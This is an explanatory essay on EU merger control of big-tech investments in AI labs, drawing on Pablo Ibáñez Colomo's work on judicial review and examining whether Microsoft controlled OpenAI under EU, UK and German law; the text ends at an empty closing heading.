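# Pablo Ibáñez Colomo and EU merger control of big-tech investments in AI labs

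## Who Ibáñez Colomo is and how EU merger law decides which deals it covers

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo is a competition lawyer from Madrid and a Professor of Law at the London School of Economics (LSE). Much of his work concerns the legal limits on what the European Commission, the EU's executive body and competition authority, can do to companies. The Commission's powers include merger control under the EU Merger Regulation (Regulation 139/2004). It reviews certain mergers and takeovers before they take effect and can block them or require changes.

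Big technology companies have tied themselves to AI labs in ways that often don't look much like takeovers, such as buying minority stakes, supplying computing power, licensing models or hiring a lab's staff. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions between leading labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. The two deals that tested the EU rules were Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its 2024 hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab whose technology it also licensed.

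According to LSE, Ibáñez Colomo also sits on the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the UK's specialist competition court, is a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges, and is a joint general editor of the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*. He co-edits Chillin'Competition, a widely read blog on EU competition law, where he and the lawyer Alfonso Lamadrid write most of the posts.

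Ibáñez Colomo's books cover subjects other than mergers, from telecoms regulation to state aid, and on the blog he mostly writes about abuse of dominance and anticompetitive agreements. But specialists take his merger work seriously. His 2025 paper *Judicial review in EU merger control*, on whether judges can separate points of law from complex economic assessments, won the mergers category of the 2026 Antitrust Writing Awards (LSE, *Pablo Ibáñez Colomo wins an Antitrust Writing Award*, 2026). In a February 2026 blog post, he announced that he would moderate the opening panel of the Commission's March conference on the future of merger control.

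Ibáñez Colomo has said little about AI deals. LSE's list of his publications has no title about them. Neither Microsoft deal is the subject of his blog posts from January to early March 2024, just after the Commission announced that it was looking at OpenAI, or from late June to early December 2024, when both cases ended. Applying his general arguments to Microsoft's deals therefore means inferring what he would say.

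### What counts as a concentration

The Commission can normally review a deal under the Merger Regulation if it is the right kind of deal and the firms are large enough.

The Regulation applies only to a kind of deal it calls a *concentration*. Under Article 3, a concentration arises when control of a business changes on a lasting basis, either because two independent firms merge or because someone acquires control of all or part of another firm. They can acquire control by buying shares or assets, by contract or by "any other means".

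*Control* means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the holder ever used its influence. In its Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice (2008), the guide to how it applies these tests, the Commission ties decisive influence to a firm's strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior managers. An investor whom the managers merely listen to doesn't have decisive influence. Nor does one who can only block changes to the company's statutes, new share issues or a winding-up, since those vetoes are ordinary protections for a minority investor's money.

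EU merger law sets no fixed percentage of shares at which a firm gains control. The simplest case is *sole control*, where one firm buys, say, 60 per cent of the votes and can then decide the company's strategy alone. The Commission also treats a shareholder as having sole control if it is the only one that can block the business plan, even though it can't push through a plan of its own.

*Joint control* exists where two or more shareholders can each block strategic decisions, so they have to agree on them. A joint venture with two equal owners is the standard example, but the shares need not be equal. An investor with 20 per cent and a contractual veto over the budget and business plan can share control with the owner of the other 80 per cent. A move from sole to joint control also counts as a new concentration, even though one of the owners already controlled the company.

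In these examples, control is legal (*de jure*) because it comes from legal rights set out in the company's documents. Control can also exist purely in fact (*de facto*). Suppose an investor holds 40 per cent of the votes in a company and thousands of small savers hold the rest. If only 70 per cent of all votes are usually present at shareholder meetings, the investor has about 57 per cent of the votes cast and will win almost every decision that needs a simple majority. The Commission looks at attendance in earlier years to judge whether this is likely to continue.

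Economic dependence can also produce *de facto* control, though more rarely. The Commission accepts in the Notice that very important long-term supply contracts, or credit from a supplier or customer, may confer decisive influence when combined with structural links such as a shareholding. This is the most important part of the test for an AI lab that runs its models in an investor's data centres, and it is much harder to apply than counting votes.

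The change in control must also be lasting. Under Article 3, a bank that buys shares to resell them within a year does not normally acquire control, provided it doesn't use its votes to steer how the company competes. A long-term contract to run someone else's business, however, can amount to a concentration. The requirement follows from the purpose of merger control, which Ibáñez Colomo described in *Vodafone/Three and the blending of competition law and regulation* (2025), a blog post on a British telecoms merger, as preventing "the harmful effects of lasting changes to market structures". There is much less reason to vet a change in advance if it is going to undo itself. The Decoder quotes Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner at the time, as saying of OpenAI that the "key question" was whether Microsoft had acquired control "on a lasting basis".

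A large stake can still fall short of control. The airline Ryanair built up a stake of nearly 30 per cent in its Irish rival Aer Lingus. The Commission blocked a full takeover in 2007 but concluded that it had no power to make Ryanair sell its existing shares, because they didn't give Ryanair control. The EU's General Court agreed in 2010. In 2013 the UK's competition authority ordered Ryanair to cut the same stake to 5 per cent.

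The UK could act because its law sets a lower threshold. The British test is material influence over a company's commercial policy, while the EU requires a lasting change of control, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *AI and EU Merger Control* (2025). US law covers acquisitions of stock or assets, and American courts have read "assets" broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) gives the example of an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, with a 27.5 per cent commission, that counted as an acquisition of assets. EU merger law would cover such a licence only if it gave somebody control of a business or part of one.

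### How large the firms must be

Firms must notify the Commission of a concentration only if their turnover, which is essentially their sales in the last financial year, is high enough. Article 1 contains two sets of turnover thresholds, and a deal has to meet only one of them.

The main set has two conditions:

- The firms' combined worldwide turnover is more than €5 billion.
- At least two of the firms each have an EU-wide turnover of more than €250 million.

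EU governments added the other set in the 1990s, to catch deals that would otherwise need separate filings in several countries. Its totals are lower but it has more conditions, all of which must hold:

- The firms' combined worldwide turnover is more than €2.5 billion.
- At least two of the firms each have an EU-wide turnover of more than €100 million.
- In each of at least three member states, the firms' combined turnover is more than €100 million.
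- In each of at least three of those same member states, at least two of the firms each have a turnover of more than €25 million.

Both sets of thresholds have one exception. If every firm involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, the deal is a national matter and the Commission does not review it.

In an ordinary takeover, "the firms" are the buyer, including its whole corporate group, and the business it buys. The seller's remaining sales don't count. A buyer therefore can't meet the thresholds alone, however big it is.

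Suppose a technology giant has annual sales of €200 billion worldwide, including €40 billion in the EU and well over €100 million in most member states. It buys all the shares in an AI start-up for €10 billion. The start-up has annual sales of €5 million in the EU and €15 million elsewhere. The purchase is plainly a concentration, because the giant goes from owning none of the start-up to owning all of it.

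The two firms' combined worldwide sales are €200.02 billion, about forty times what the main set of thresholds requires. But that set also requires two firms to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, and only one does. The alternative set isn't met either, because it requires two firms to each have EU sales of more than €100 million, including more than €25 million in each of three countries, and the start-up has only €5 million in the whole EU. So no EU notification is due.

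The purchase would not have to be notified even at a price of €100 billion, because price is not one of the criteria in Article 1. The rules would cover it only if the start-up's EU sales were more than fifty times their present level, or more than twenty times with enough of those sales in each of three countries.

The gene-sequencing company Illumina bought Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests, in a deal that valued Grail at $7.1 billion. Agence Europe's *Illumina/Grail merger, EU General Court rules for first time on referral mechanism* reports that the deal still fell below the EU turnover thresholds. According to Legal Dive, the Commission argued that Grail's revenue did not reflect its competitive significance and cited the valuation as evidence.

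Turnover does seem a poor guide to the importance of a young company that has so far focused on research, but it is easy to check and hard to dispute. A firm can read the figure off its accounts before it signs a deal, whereas two sets of economists can argue about "competitive significance" for a year.

The thresholds can also be too broad. When two companies create a new joint venture, the thresholds apply to the parents' sales, so a venture that has never sold anything may need the Commission's clearance if it will operate as an independent business on a lasting basis. An AI deal can come under EU merger control this way. Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission received notification of OpenAI OpCo, SoftBank Group Corp* (2026) records that on 7 April 2026 the Commission received notification of a concentration involving OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and SB OAI Japan, the two companies'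 joint venture in Japan.

### Why jurisdiction comes before harm

The Commission considers whether a deal is bad for competition only after the deal has passed both tests. The standard, as Ibáñez Colomo's 2025 paper sets out, is whether the concentration would "significantly impede effective competition". This is an economic assessment of market shares, likely prices, what rivals would do and whether a promising competitor would disappear.

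The order follows partly from the limits of the Commission's legal power. The Commission has only the powers that EU legislators gave it, and the Merger Regulation lets it review concentrations of a certain size. A contract that doesn't change who controls a company isn't a concentration, however strong the evidence of harm.

The tests also leave out harm for a practical reason. Firms must notify a deal that passes both tests, and they must not complete it until the Commission clears it. If they do, the Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of their turnover. Firms need to know whether these duties apply before they close a deal, and an assessment of harm can take the Commission many months. If the duty to notify depended on harm, nobody could be sure that it existed until the investigation was over.

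The same line also divides work between the Commission and national authorities. Once a concentration meets the EU thresholds, member states generally can't apply their own merger laws to it, so companies deal with one authority rather than several. Below the thresholds, national law applies, though a member state can in some cases ask the Commission to review the deal under Article 22 of the Regulation. This division would be very hard to apply if it depended on a contested forecast about competition.

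Under this arrangement, a harmful deal can go unexamined, so a finding that a deal falls outside the Regulation is not evidence that it is harmless. Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection fell outside it for different reasons. The Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so there was no concentration and the Commission did not need to consider turnover. It did find a concentration in the Inflection deal. The law firm Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval* quotes the Commission's reasoning that the arrangements transferred Inflection's market position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. But WilmerHale notes that Inflection's turnover was too low to meet either the EU thresholds or those of the member states.

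## His argument that merger control must stay bound by law

A company can challenge a Commission merger decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Ibáñez Colomo's work on mergers is largely about how closely these courts should review the Commission's decisions. He accepts that the Commission can choose its own priorities, such as large digital platforms, but objects when it in effect decides what the law means, merger by merger, while the courts check only whether it has been reasonable.

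### The two standards of review

The EU courts apply full review to questions of both law and fact. Ibáñez Colomo (2022) explains in *Law, Policy, Expertise* that the Commission's reading of a provision has to be correct, not just reasonable. If the judges read the provision differently, their reading prevails.

The courts have particular reason to be strict here because the Commission both investigates and decides cases. In *Menarini* (2011), a case about Italy's competition authority, the European Court of Human Rights accepted this arrangement provided that a court can fully review the authority's decisions.

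The Commission has a margin of discretion in complex economic assessments, and the courts look only for manifest errors rather than redoing the analysis. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a packaging merger, the Court of Justice held that the courts must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions.

Suppose the Commission blocks a merger because it expects prices to rise by 7 per cent, while the companies' economists expect 2 per cent. Under manifest error review, the court checks whether the Commission used sound data and a method that can support its forecast, without choosing between the two figures. If the companies argue instead that even a 7 per cent rise isn't a "significant" impediment to competition under the Regulation, they raise a question of law, which the court must decide for itself.

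The two kinds of question are often hard to separate in practice. In his 2025 paper, *Judicial review in EU merger control: towards deference on issues of law?*, Ibáñez Colomo asks whether the two standards can coexist or whether one will become more like the other. He worries that manifest error review will spread to questions of law.

He had described one source of that pull in 2022. When judges annul a decision because the Commission misread the law, they also disrupt the policy behind it, so they may be tempted to hold back. EU judges and their clerks have voiced this concern. But Ibáñez Colomo concedes that it is hard to show the courts are too deferential. A court can dismiss a challenge after examining it thoroughly, so the share of decisions that judges annul is a poor measure of deference. He instead bases his case on how the Commission and the courts define legal tests.

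### The 2021 argument: a test that almost any merger could fail

In 2016 the Commission blocked a merger between Three and O2, two of the UK's four mobile networks. Chillin'Competition's *Hutchison/Telefonica UK blocked* (2016) asked whether the Commission's powers over such deals were a matter of "law or discretion".

The question arose because the EU changed the test in 2004. Previously, the Commission had to show that a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, held by one firm or by several together. This left a gap, because in a market with only a few firms, prices can rise after a merger even if the merged firm isn't dominant and nobody is colluding. The current Regulation therefore covers any merger that would significantly impede effective competition. That makes more economic sense, but the courts had spent decades working out what dominance meant and had no precedents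 for "significant".

Every merger between competitors removes some competition, so a lot depends on that word. Ibáñez Colomo took it up in *EU Merger Control Between Law and Discretion* (2021). In the blog post announcing the paper, Chillin'Competition's *NEW PAPER* (2021), he summarised an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The Commission judged the Three/O2 merger against an open list of factors, any of which might or might not matter in a particular case.
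2. It also read the factors loosely. For example, it said that an "important competitive force" need not stand out from its rivals.
3. On that reading almost any firm could qualify, and almost any merger between competitors could fail the test.
4. Such a test gives judges no line between lawful and unlawful mergers. They can only review how the Commission weighed the factors, which is a complex economic assessment, so they end up looking for manifest errors.
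5. But the test is a question of law, which the courts must review in full. The Commission's reading is therefore hard to square with the Regulation.

The General Court had taken a similar view in May 2020, when it annulled the Commission's decision in *CK Telecoms*. It required the Commission to show that the merger would remove important competitive constraints that the two firms placed on each other and reduce the pressure on their remaining rivals. The firms had to be *particularly* close competitors, or one of them had to stand out from its rivals as a competitive force.

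Ibáñez Colomo compares this with *Airtours* (2002), where the General Court annulled the Commission's ban on a merger of British package-holiday companies. The Commission had argued that the remaining firms would be collectively dominant, but in his view it had defined collective dominance so broadly that almost any market with few firms would qualify. The court set stricter conditions. The firms must be able to monitor each other and punish any firm that departs from their common policy, and customers or outside rivals must be unable to undermine that policy. Companies can check whether these conditions are met before they sign a deal.

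He finds the same pattern outside merger law. In *AKZO* (1991), the Commission wanted to judge aggressive pricing by a dominant firm on a broad range of considerations, but the Court of Justice required evidence of prices below cost.

Two readers challenged the 2021 paper in the comments under the post. One of them, Justin, pointed out that the General Court had only said that any firm *in an oligopolistic market* could count as an important competitive force, so the Commission wasn't claiming power over every merger between competitors. Ibáñez Colomo replied that there is no workable way to tell oligopolies from other markets. That seems too quick, since economists can at least tell a market with four sellers from one with four hundred, though few of the mergers the Commission examines closely are in markets with that many sellers.

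The other reader, Elias Deutscher, who had written his own paper on the case, noted that economists have studied these mergers for more than thirty years. They know what to look at, such as how readily customers switch between the two firms and how large the firms' profit margins are. Ibáñez Colomo agreed that these are the right factors, but said they don't show where an insignificant loss of competition becomes a significant one.

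### The 2025 argument: why judges may defer anyway

In his 2022 article, Ibáñez Colomo suggested that the courts were relying less and less on the Commission's margin of discretion, and his best example was the General Court's judgment in *CK Telecoms*. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2023 and sent the case back.

The Court of Justice agreed with him on the principle. It held that the Commission has no discretion over what terms such as "close competitors" mean, and that the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. But it then defined those terms loosely itself. Merging firms needn't be particularly close competitors. An important competitive force need only matter more than its market share suggests, and one market can contain several. The Court also rejected the General Court's two-part test, partly because under that test an increase in the merged firm's own market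 power could never be enough to block a deal.

Suppose mobile networks A and B want to merge, and that when customers leave A, 40 per cent go to B, 30 per cent to C and 30 per cent to D. Under the General Court's approach, A and B probably aren't particularly close competitors, because most of the customers A loses go to C or D. Under the Court of Justice's approach, the Commission can count their closeness against the deal, because B is a closer substitute for A than C or D is. How much it counts depends on the rest of the market. To review that judgment in full, a judge would have to study how customers switch and weigh the result against everything else, which is the Commission's job.

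In the core argument of his 2025 paper, Ibáñez Colomo says that judges have two bad options if a legal term has no meaning until somebody has analysed the market. They can redo the analysis and become a second competition authority, a role that the EU treaties don't allow and that judges aren't well equipped for. Or they can defer and let the Commission decide what the law means. He expects them to defer, while still saying that they review the law in full. In practice, they would ask whether the Commission's reading was reasonable and whether the Commission had considered everything relevant.

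The Court of Justice also made it harder to annul a Commission decision over a legal mistake. If the Commission misreads one factor, the General Court can't annul the decision for that reason alone and must check whether the remaining findings are enough to support it.

One commenter under his blog post *NEW PAPER* (2025) couldn't see why "particularly close" was a hard boundary if "significant" wasn't. This is perhaps the most awkward objection for him, because both are words of degree. The paper's answer is that the General Court was looking for a difference in kind, such as two firms whose products are the only real substitutes for each other. That distinction helps when nearly all the customers leaving one firm choose the other, but it doesn't settle cases where 60 per cent do.

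Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, gave a more practical answer to the General Court's worry. She pointed out that the Commission hadn't blocked every merger between competitors, and argued that the test could therefore hardly be as loose as critics feared. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) supports her first point, reporting that the Commission approved more than 99 per cent of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years. Ibáñez Colomo replies that discretion means being free to choose which mergers to block, which is compatible with a high approval rate.

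Others doubt that anything has changed. *Putting Limits on Judicial Creativity*, a commentary on Kokott's opinion, notes that the merger test has been "expressly qualified as a complex economic assessment" and treats her opinion as restating existing law. The law firm BCLP's *Another SIEC in the wall* likewise describes the judgment as restoring the Commission's wide discretion. If they are right, the deference that Ibáñez Colomo fears is the old position, from which the General Court's 2020 judgment departed.

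There is also little evidence for his forecast so far. He cites commentators who found the General Court gentler in *thyssenkrupp*, a later merger case, than in *CK Telecoms*. Manifest error review can also still go against the Commission. In *CK Telecoms*, the General Court held that a standard calculation of the merged firm's incentive to raise prices was useful for screening deals but not a credible forecast, and nobody challenged that finding on appeal.

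### Room to experiment, and the case for precaution

Ibáñez Colomo takes the case for deference seriously. Technology changes fast, and an authority that must convince a court its reading of the law is correct has good reason to avoid new theories. His example is "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one before it can grow into a rival. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines, such a target would usually be too far from competing with the buyer for the Commission to intervene. With more deference, the Commission could broaden the definition of a potential competitor to include such targets.

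Another example is *Booking/eTraveli*, where the Commission blocked the hotel-booking company's purchase of a flight-booking firm. The two weren't competitors, but the Commission argued that the deal would strengthen Booking's "ecosystem" of travel services and so its dominance in hotels. The ecosystem theory was developed by management scholars, not economists. Ibáñez Colomo points out that the mainstream view in economics now limits what the Commission can do, whereas under deference the Commission could choose a tentative theory from any discipline to justify going further.

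He doubts that giving the Commission more freedom would produce better results. Companies would find it harder to predict which deals are lawful, and some untested theories will turn out to be wrong. The Commission would probably miss fewer harmful mergers, but it could also block more harmless ones. He adds that court defeats have made the Commission better at its job in the past. It appointed its first chief competition economist in 2003, the year after the General Court annulled three of its merger bans, including the one in *Airtours*.

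Ibáñez Colomo makes a related argument about the new rules for digital markets in *Be Careful What You Wish For*. He says the rules rest on a belief that authorities with fewer constraints will act faster and impose bolder remedies. In the subtitle, he warns that such discretion may not be in the authorities' own interest.

In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, the competition scholar Ioannis Lianos makes a much stronger case for early action. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, and he argues that nobody has reliable ones for technologies such as AI. Sometimes nobody can even list the possible outcomes. Competition authorities have often acted on digital markets only after one firm had pulled far ahead, when the harm was hard to reverse. He therefore proposes a precautionary principle, under which authorities should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger when there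 is credible evidence of a serious and irreversible threat. They could use presumptions against certain conduct and adjust their remedies as they learn more.

Ibáñez Colomo's point about errors doesn't fully answer this. Lianos can accept that precaution produces more false alarms, because he thinks missed dangers do more harm. They then disagree about how bad and how permanent the harm would be if regulators missed a dangerous AI deal, which a theory of judicial review can't settle.

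But merger control can be precautionary without courts deferring to the Commission. Legislators could presume that any merger above a certain size is harmful unless the companies prove otherwise. The 2025 paper discusses a proposal of this kind by Filippo Lancieri and Tommaso Valletti. Such a rule might block too many deals, but companies would know it in advance and judges could apply it in full. Ibáñez Colomo objects on constitutional grounds to the Commission reaching the same result by itself, through a margin of discretion that no legislator gave it.

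### The 2026 merger guidelines

The Commission has since rewritten its guidance. On 30 April 2026 it published a draft of nearly 100 pages and said it might already use the new approaches in suitable cases, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026). The Commission adopted the final text on 7 December. The new guidelines replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups.

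The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the draft explicitly gave the Commission a margin of discretion in weighing price against other factors, including innovation, privacy, sustainability and resilience. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, called the framework "broader and more discretionary" in *The Commission's proposed Merger Guidelines* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that urged restraint in its comments on the draft, found the phrase "margin of discretion" in at least four paragraphs. It also pointed to a passage that let the Commission depart from the guidelines "if necessary". ICLE accepted that this passage reflected the case law, but warned that guidelines with so much discretion would do little to constrain the Commission.

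Ibáñez Colomo's 2025 paper argues that the courts owe no deference to a new version of the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission can't gain power over the law by writing it into its own guidance. If it blocks a killer acquisition, judges will still have to decide whether the Regulation allows that theory of harm and under what conditions. Applying his argument to the 2026 text is an inference, but a long list of factors with no fixed weights would be a harder problem for him, because he thinks judges can't fully review that kind of test, however firmly they insist on their right to do so.

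The guidelines matter less for whether the Commission can review an AI partnership. The draft's passage on licences, alliances and other links between firms concerns the assessment of harm, not whether an investor has control. ICLE objected to that passage and gave Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of such a link.

### Is control a question of law, fact or economic judgement?

Ibáñez Colomo's two papers are about the test for harm, but this section applies his reasoning to the test for control. Under Article 3 of the Regulation, control depends on "the considerations of fact or law involved". The article doesn't mention economics, which suggests that his reasoning may apply to control too.

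Parts of the question are plainly legal, such as whether a veto over the annual budget amounts to decisive influence and whether a supply contract can ever give such influence to a company with no votes. If these are questions of law, the Commission can't widen the concept of control just because AI labs have found new ways to raise money. It can propose a wider reading, but a court that disagrees will replace that reading with its own.

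Other parts are factual, such as who holds which votes, what a contract says and whether the lab's managers have ever needed the investor's consent. Here the Commission could find that the investor has control even if the arrangement looks harmless on paper, but it would have to prove the facts, and judges could examine the evidence in full.

His worry has most force when a lab depends economically on an investor. A lab might, for example, train its models in the investor's data centres. To decide whether this gives the investor decisive influence, the Commission might have to estimate how long a move to another supplier would take, what it would cost and whether the investor could credibly threaten to cut the lab off. If judges treated the whole question as a complex economic assessment, the Commission could find control in one partnership and no control in a very similar one, and the courts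 might uphold both findings. Companies would then struggle to know whether they had to notify a deal.

His reasoning therefore suggests treating control as a legal concept with a meaning fixed in advance, and using economics to help establish the facts. The Court of Justice gave this view some support in its 2024 *Illumina* judgment, which treated legal certainty as central to a dispute about the Commission's power to review a deal. But a clear definition is also easy to avoid, because an investor can give up the board seat and the veto while keeping the contract on which the lab depends.

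## Microsoft–OpenAI: when a minority investment amounts to control

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and it invested again in March 2021. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it agreed to invest another $10 billion. By then it had committed about $13 billion in total and was OpenAI's largest investor.

For this money, Microsoft got a right to capped returns rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which set up a company in 2019 to raise capital. Investors in the company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit, which also controlled the company's strategy. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives the fullest public account of the terms in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), though it removed many details at the companies'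 request.

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later it hired Altman to lead a new research lab, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board. In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

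According to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025), this was when antitrust agencies began to worry. The CMA opened an investigation on 8 December. On 9 January 2024 the Commission said it was also examining the relationship under its merger rules, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### The Commission's answer

People who spoke to Fortune said that by April 2024 the Commission had decided against a formal investigation, because Microsoft didn't control OpenAI's direction. Vestager confirmed this in a speech on 28 June, reproduced in IEU Monitoring (2024). She said the January 2023 deal, Altman's dismissal and return, and the observer seat had prompted the check. After "a thorough review", the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

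The Commission found that it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not approve the partnership or assess its effects on competition. Microsoft would have to notify the Commission if it later gained control of OpenAI and the firms met the turnover thresholds.

The Commission doesn't appear to have published a reasoned decision, and a July 2024 post on Oxford Law Blogs remarked on how little anybody knew about its assessment. When Vestager spoke, Microsoft still had its observer seat and was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. The Commission thought either that even this combination fell short of decisive influence or that the influence wouldn't last. These are different readings of Article 3, and another investor planning a similar deal would want to know which one applies.

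Given how much weight Ibáñez Colomo puts on predictability, one can infer that the missing reasons would bother him more than the outcome.

### Which of Microsoft's rights could give it control

Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits was probably the least important of its rights for control, though it was the most eye-catching. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Microsoft was to receive 75 per cent of profits until it had recovered its investment, and then a 49 per cent stake. Such a claim gives an investor a strong interest in how a company is run, but no say in it. At most, it might count as the structural link that the Commission looks for before it treats economic dependence as control.

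Microsoft also had few useful votes. Under the 2023 agreement, investors could vote only on matters that typically protect a financial investor, and the non-profit managed everything else through a subsidiary. Shareholder meetings didn't decide strategy, so the usual calculation of who wins at them was irrelevant.

Microsoft's vetoes were of the same kind. OpenAI complained to the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights as leverage over OpenAI's planned restructuring. The CMA classed that right as an investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Under EU law, such a veto doesn't normally give control, even if its holder can obtain favourable terms in return for consent.

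The observer seat also gave Microsoft little power, because an observer hears what the directors are planning but can't vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, after about seven months. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements it could have appointed a full director to the non-profit's board, but it never did. An unused right can still count towards control under Article 3, but one director can't normally outvote the rest of a board.

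The exclusive supply of computing power is much harder to dismiss. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of it to train and run its models, and for years could buy it only from Microsoft. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's position had held back OpenAI's sales and its work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft had a contract running to 2030 and was OpenAI's largest investor, so on paper the Commission's guidance on economic dependence fits the case fairly well.

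However, Microsoft would have hurt itself by cutting OpenAI off, because it had billions of dollars in the company and had built OpenAI's models into its own products. A threat to switch off the servers unless OpenAI adopted Microsoft's business plan would therefore not have been very credible. Smaller threats, such as delivering new capacity slowly or refusing permission to buy elsewhere, would have been credible. They could have won concessions on particular deals, but it's less clear that they would have let Microsoft settle OpenAI's budget or choose its managers.

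The licence, the last possible source of control, gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology but not control of its business. It was exclusive, with some exceptions, including one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. However, OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. It went on selling ChatGPT and in August 2023 launched a version for large companies that competed for Microsoft's own customers.

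### The same facts under UK and German law

The CMA also closed its case for lack of jurisdiction, on 5 March 2025, but it applied a different test. UK law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, *de facto* control of that policy, and a controlling interest. A move up from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This helped Microsoft, because the CMA has only four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the important facts come out, whichever is later. It was far too late to review the influence gained in 2019. The CMA hadn't looked at the deal then because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft briefed it on the new investment in February 2023, the CMA again did nothing, on the grounds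 that Microsoft's influence probably hadn't changed. The only remaining question was whether Microsoft had moved up to *de facto* control.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a US research group critical of big technology companies, lists time limits like this among the targets of "clever lawyering". It sums up Microsoft's defence as the argument that regulators already found influence years ago, so the new and much larger investment changes nothing. The defence is legally sound but unattractive, because it lets an investor take a small stake in a lab too young to interest regulators and then put in ten times as much without a review.

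Germany's Federal Cartel Office had faced a similar problem before Altman's dismissal, in a decision that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2024) dates to 25 September 2023. German law also covers investments that fall short of control but bring competitively significant influence. The office thought Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019. But OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany then, so Microsoft hadn't needed to notify the investment. By 2023 OpenAI had many German users, but Microsoft's influence was no longer new.

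Timing could have mattered in the EU too. OpenAI had worldwide revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024, according to the CMA, but it had only just launched ChatGPT when it signed the January 2023 deal. If Microsoft had gained control then, OpenAI's 2022 EU turnover would almost certainly have been too low for the Merger Regulation to apply.

The UK finding doesn't prove that the Commission was right, though, because the two regimes define control differently. For the CMA, the ability to block a company's policies points to material influence, while *de facto* control requires the power to *determine* them. Under EU law, a shareholder who can block the business plan may have control even without the power to set policy. Microsoft doesn't seem to have had such a veto, but the CMA wasn't assessing whether it did.

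### Was dependence control in substance?

Foxglove, a British campaign group, argues in *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024) that the events of November 2023 revealed Microsoft to be "actually calling the shots at OpenAI". It worried that OpenAI might otherwise have become a challenger to Microsoft. The ICCL urged the Commission to review the deal and found it highly unsatisfactory that several rounds of investment had gone through without an investigation.

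The CMA had access to both companies' internal documents, and some of what it found supports the campaigners. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft used that position. In 2023, OpenAI had asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead.

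The CMA found that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the crisis. The board hadn't consulted Microsoft about dismissing Altman, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards. It was consulted on the new board only through Altman. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition that pressured the board.

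OpenAI sacked its chief executive without asking Microsoft, and I doubt anyone would say an investor controls a company that can do that. But the decision was quickly reversed, which is harder for Microsoft's side to explain. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, as any rich company could, but also the computing power and a licence to the technology they had been working on, which few others could. Still, this shows only that Microsoft could defeat one decision in an emergency, when most of the staff were on the same side. Decisive influence has to last beyond the emergency and extend to ordinary strategy.

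ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, argues in its *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership* (2023) that the partnership was a collaboration and not a merger, because the two firms kept separate governance and operations. ITIF is right about the formal structure, but that alone can't settle the question, because commercial reality also matters under both UK and EU law.

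Vestager said in the same speech that the Commission generally considers these deals pro-competitive, since they give AI developers the inputs they need. A lab that can't raise billions for computing power won't be able to compete. She added that the deals can also entrench strong market positions, especially through exclusivity. But whether a deal helps or harms competition doesn't determine who controls OpenAI. If a deal gives the investor control and is good for competition, the Commission should review it and approve it.

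The public evidence supports strong influence better than it supports control. But the CMA was judging the partnership as it stood in March 2025, and it might have found the case harder a year earlier, because it relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft had replaced its exclusivity over new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, though it remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies build on its models. It had also let OpenAI seek capacity elsewhere, including through Stargate, a data-centre project with an initial $100 billion.

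### What has changed since

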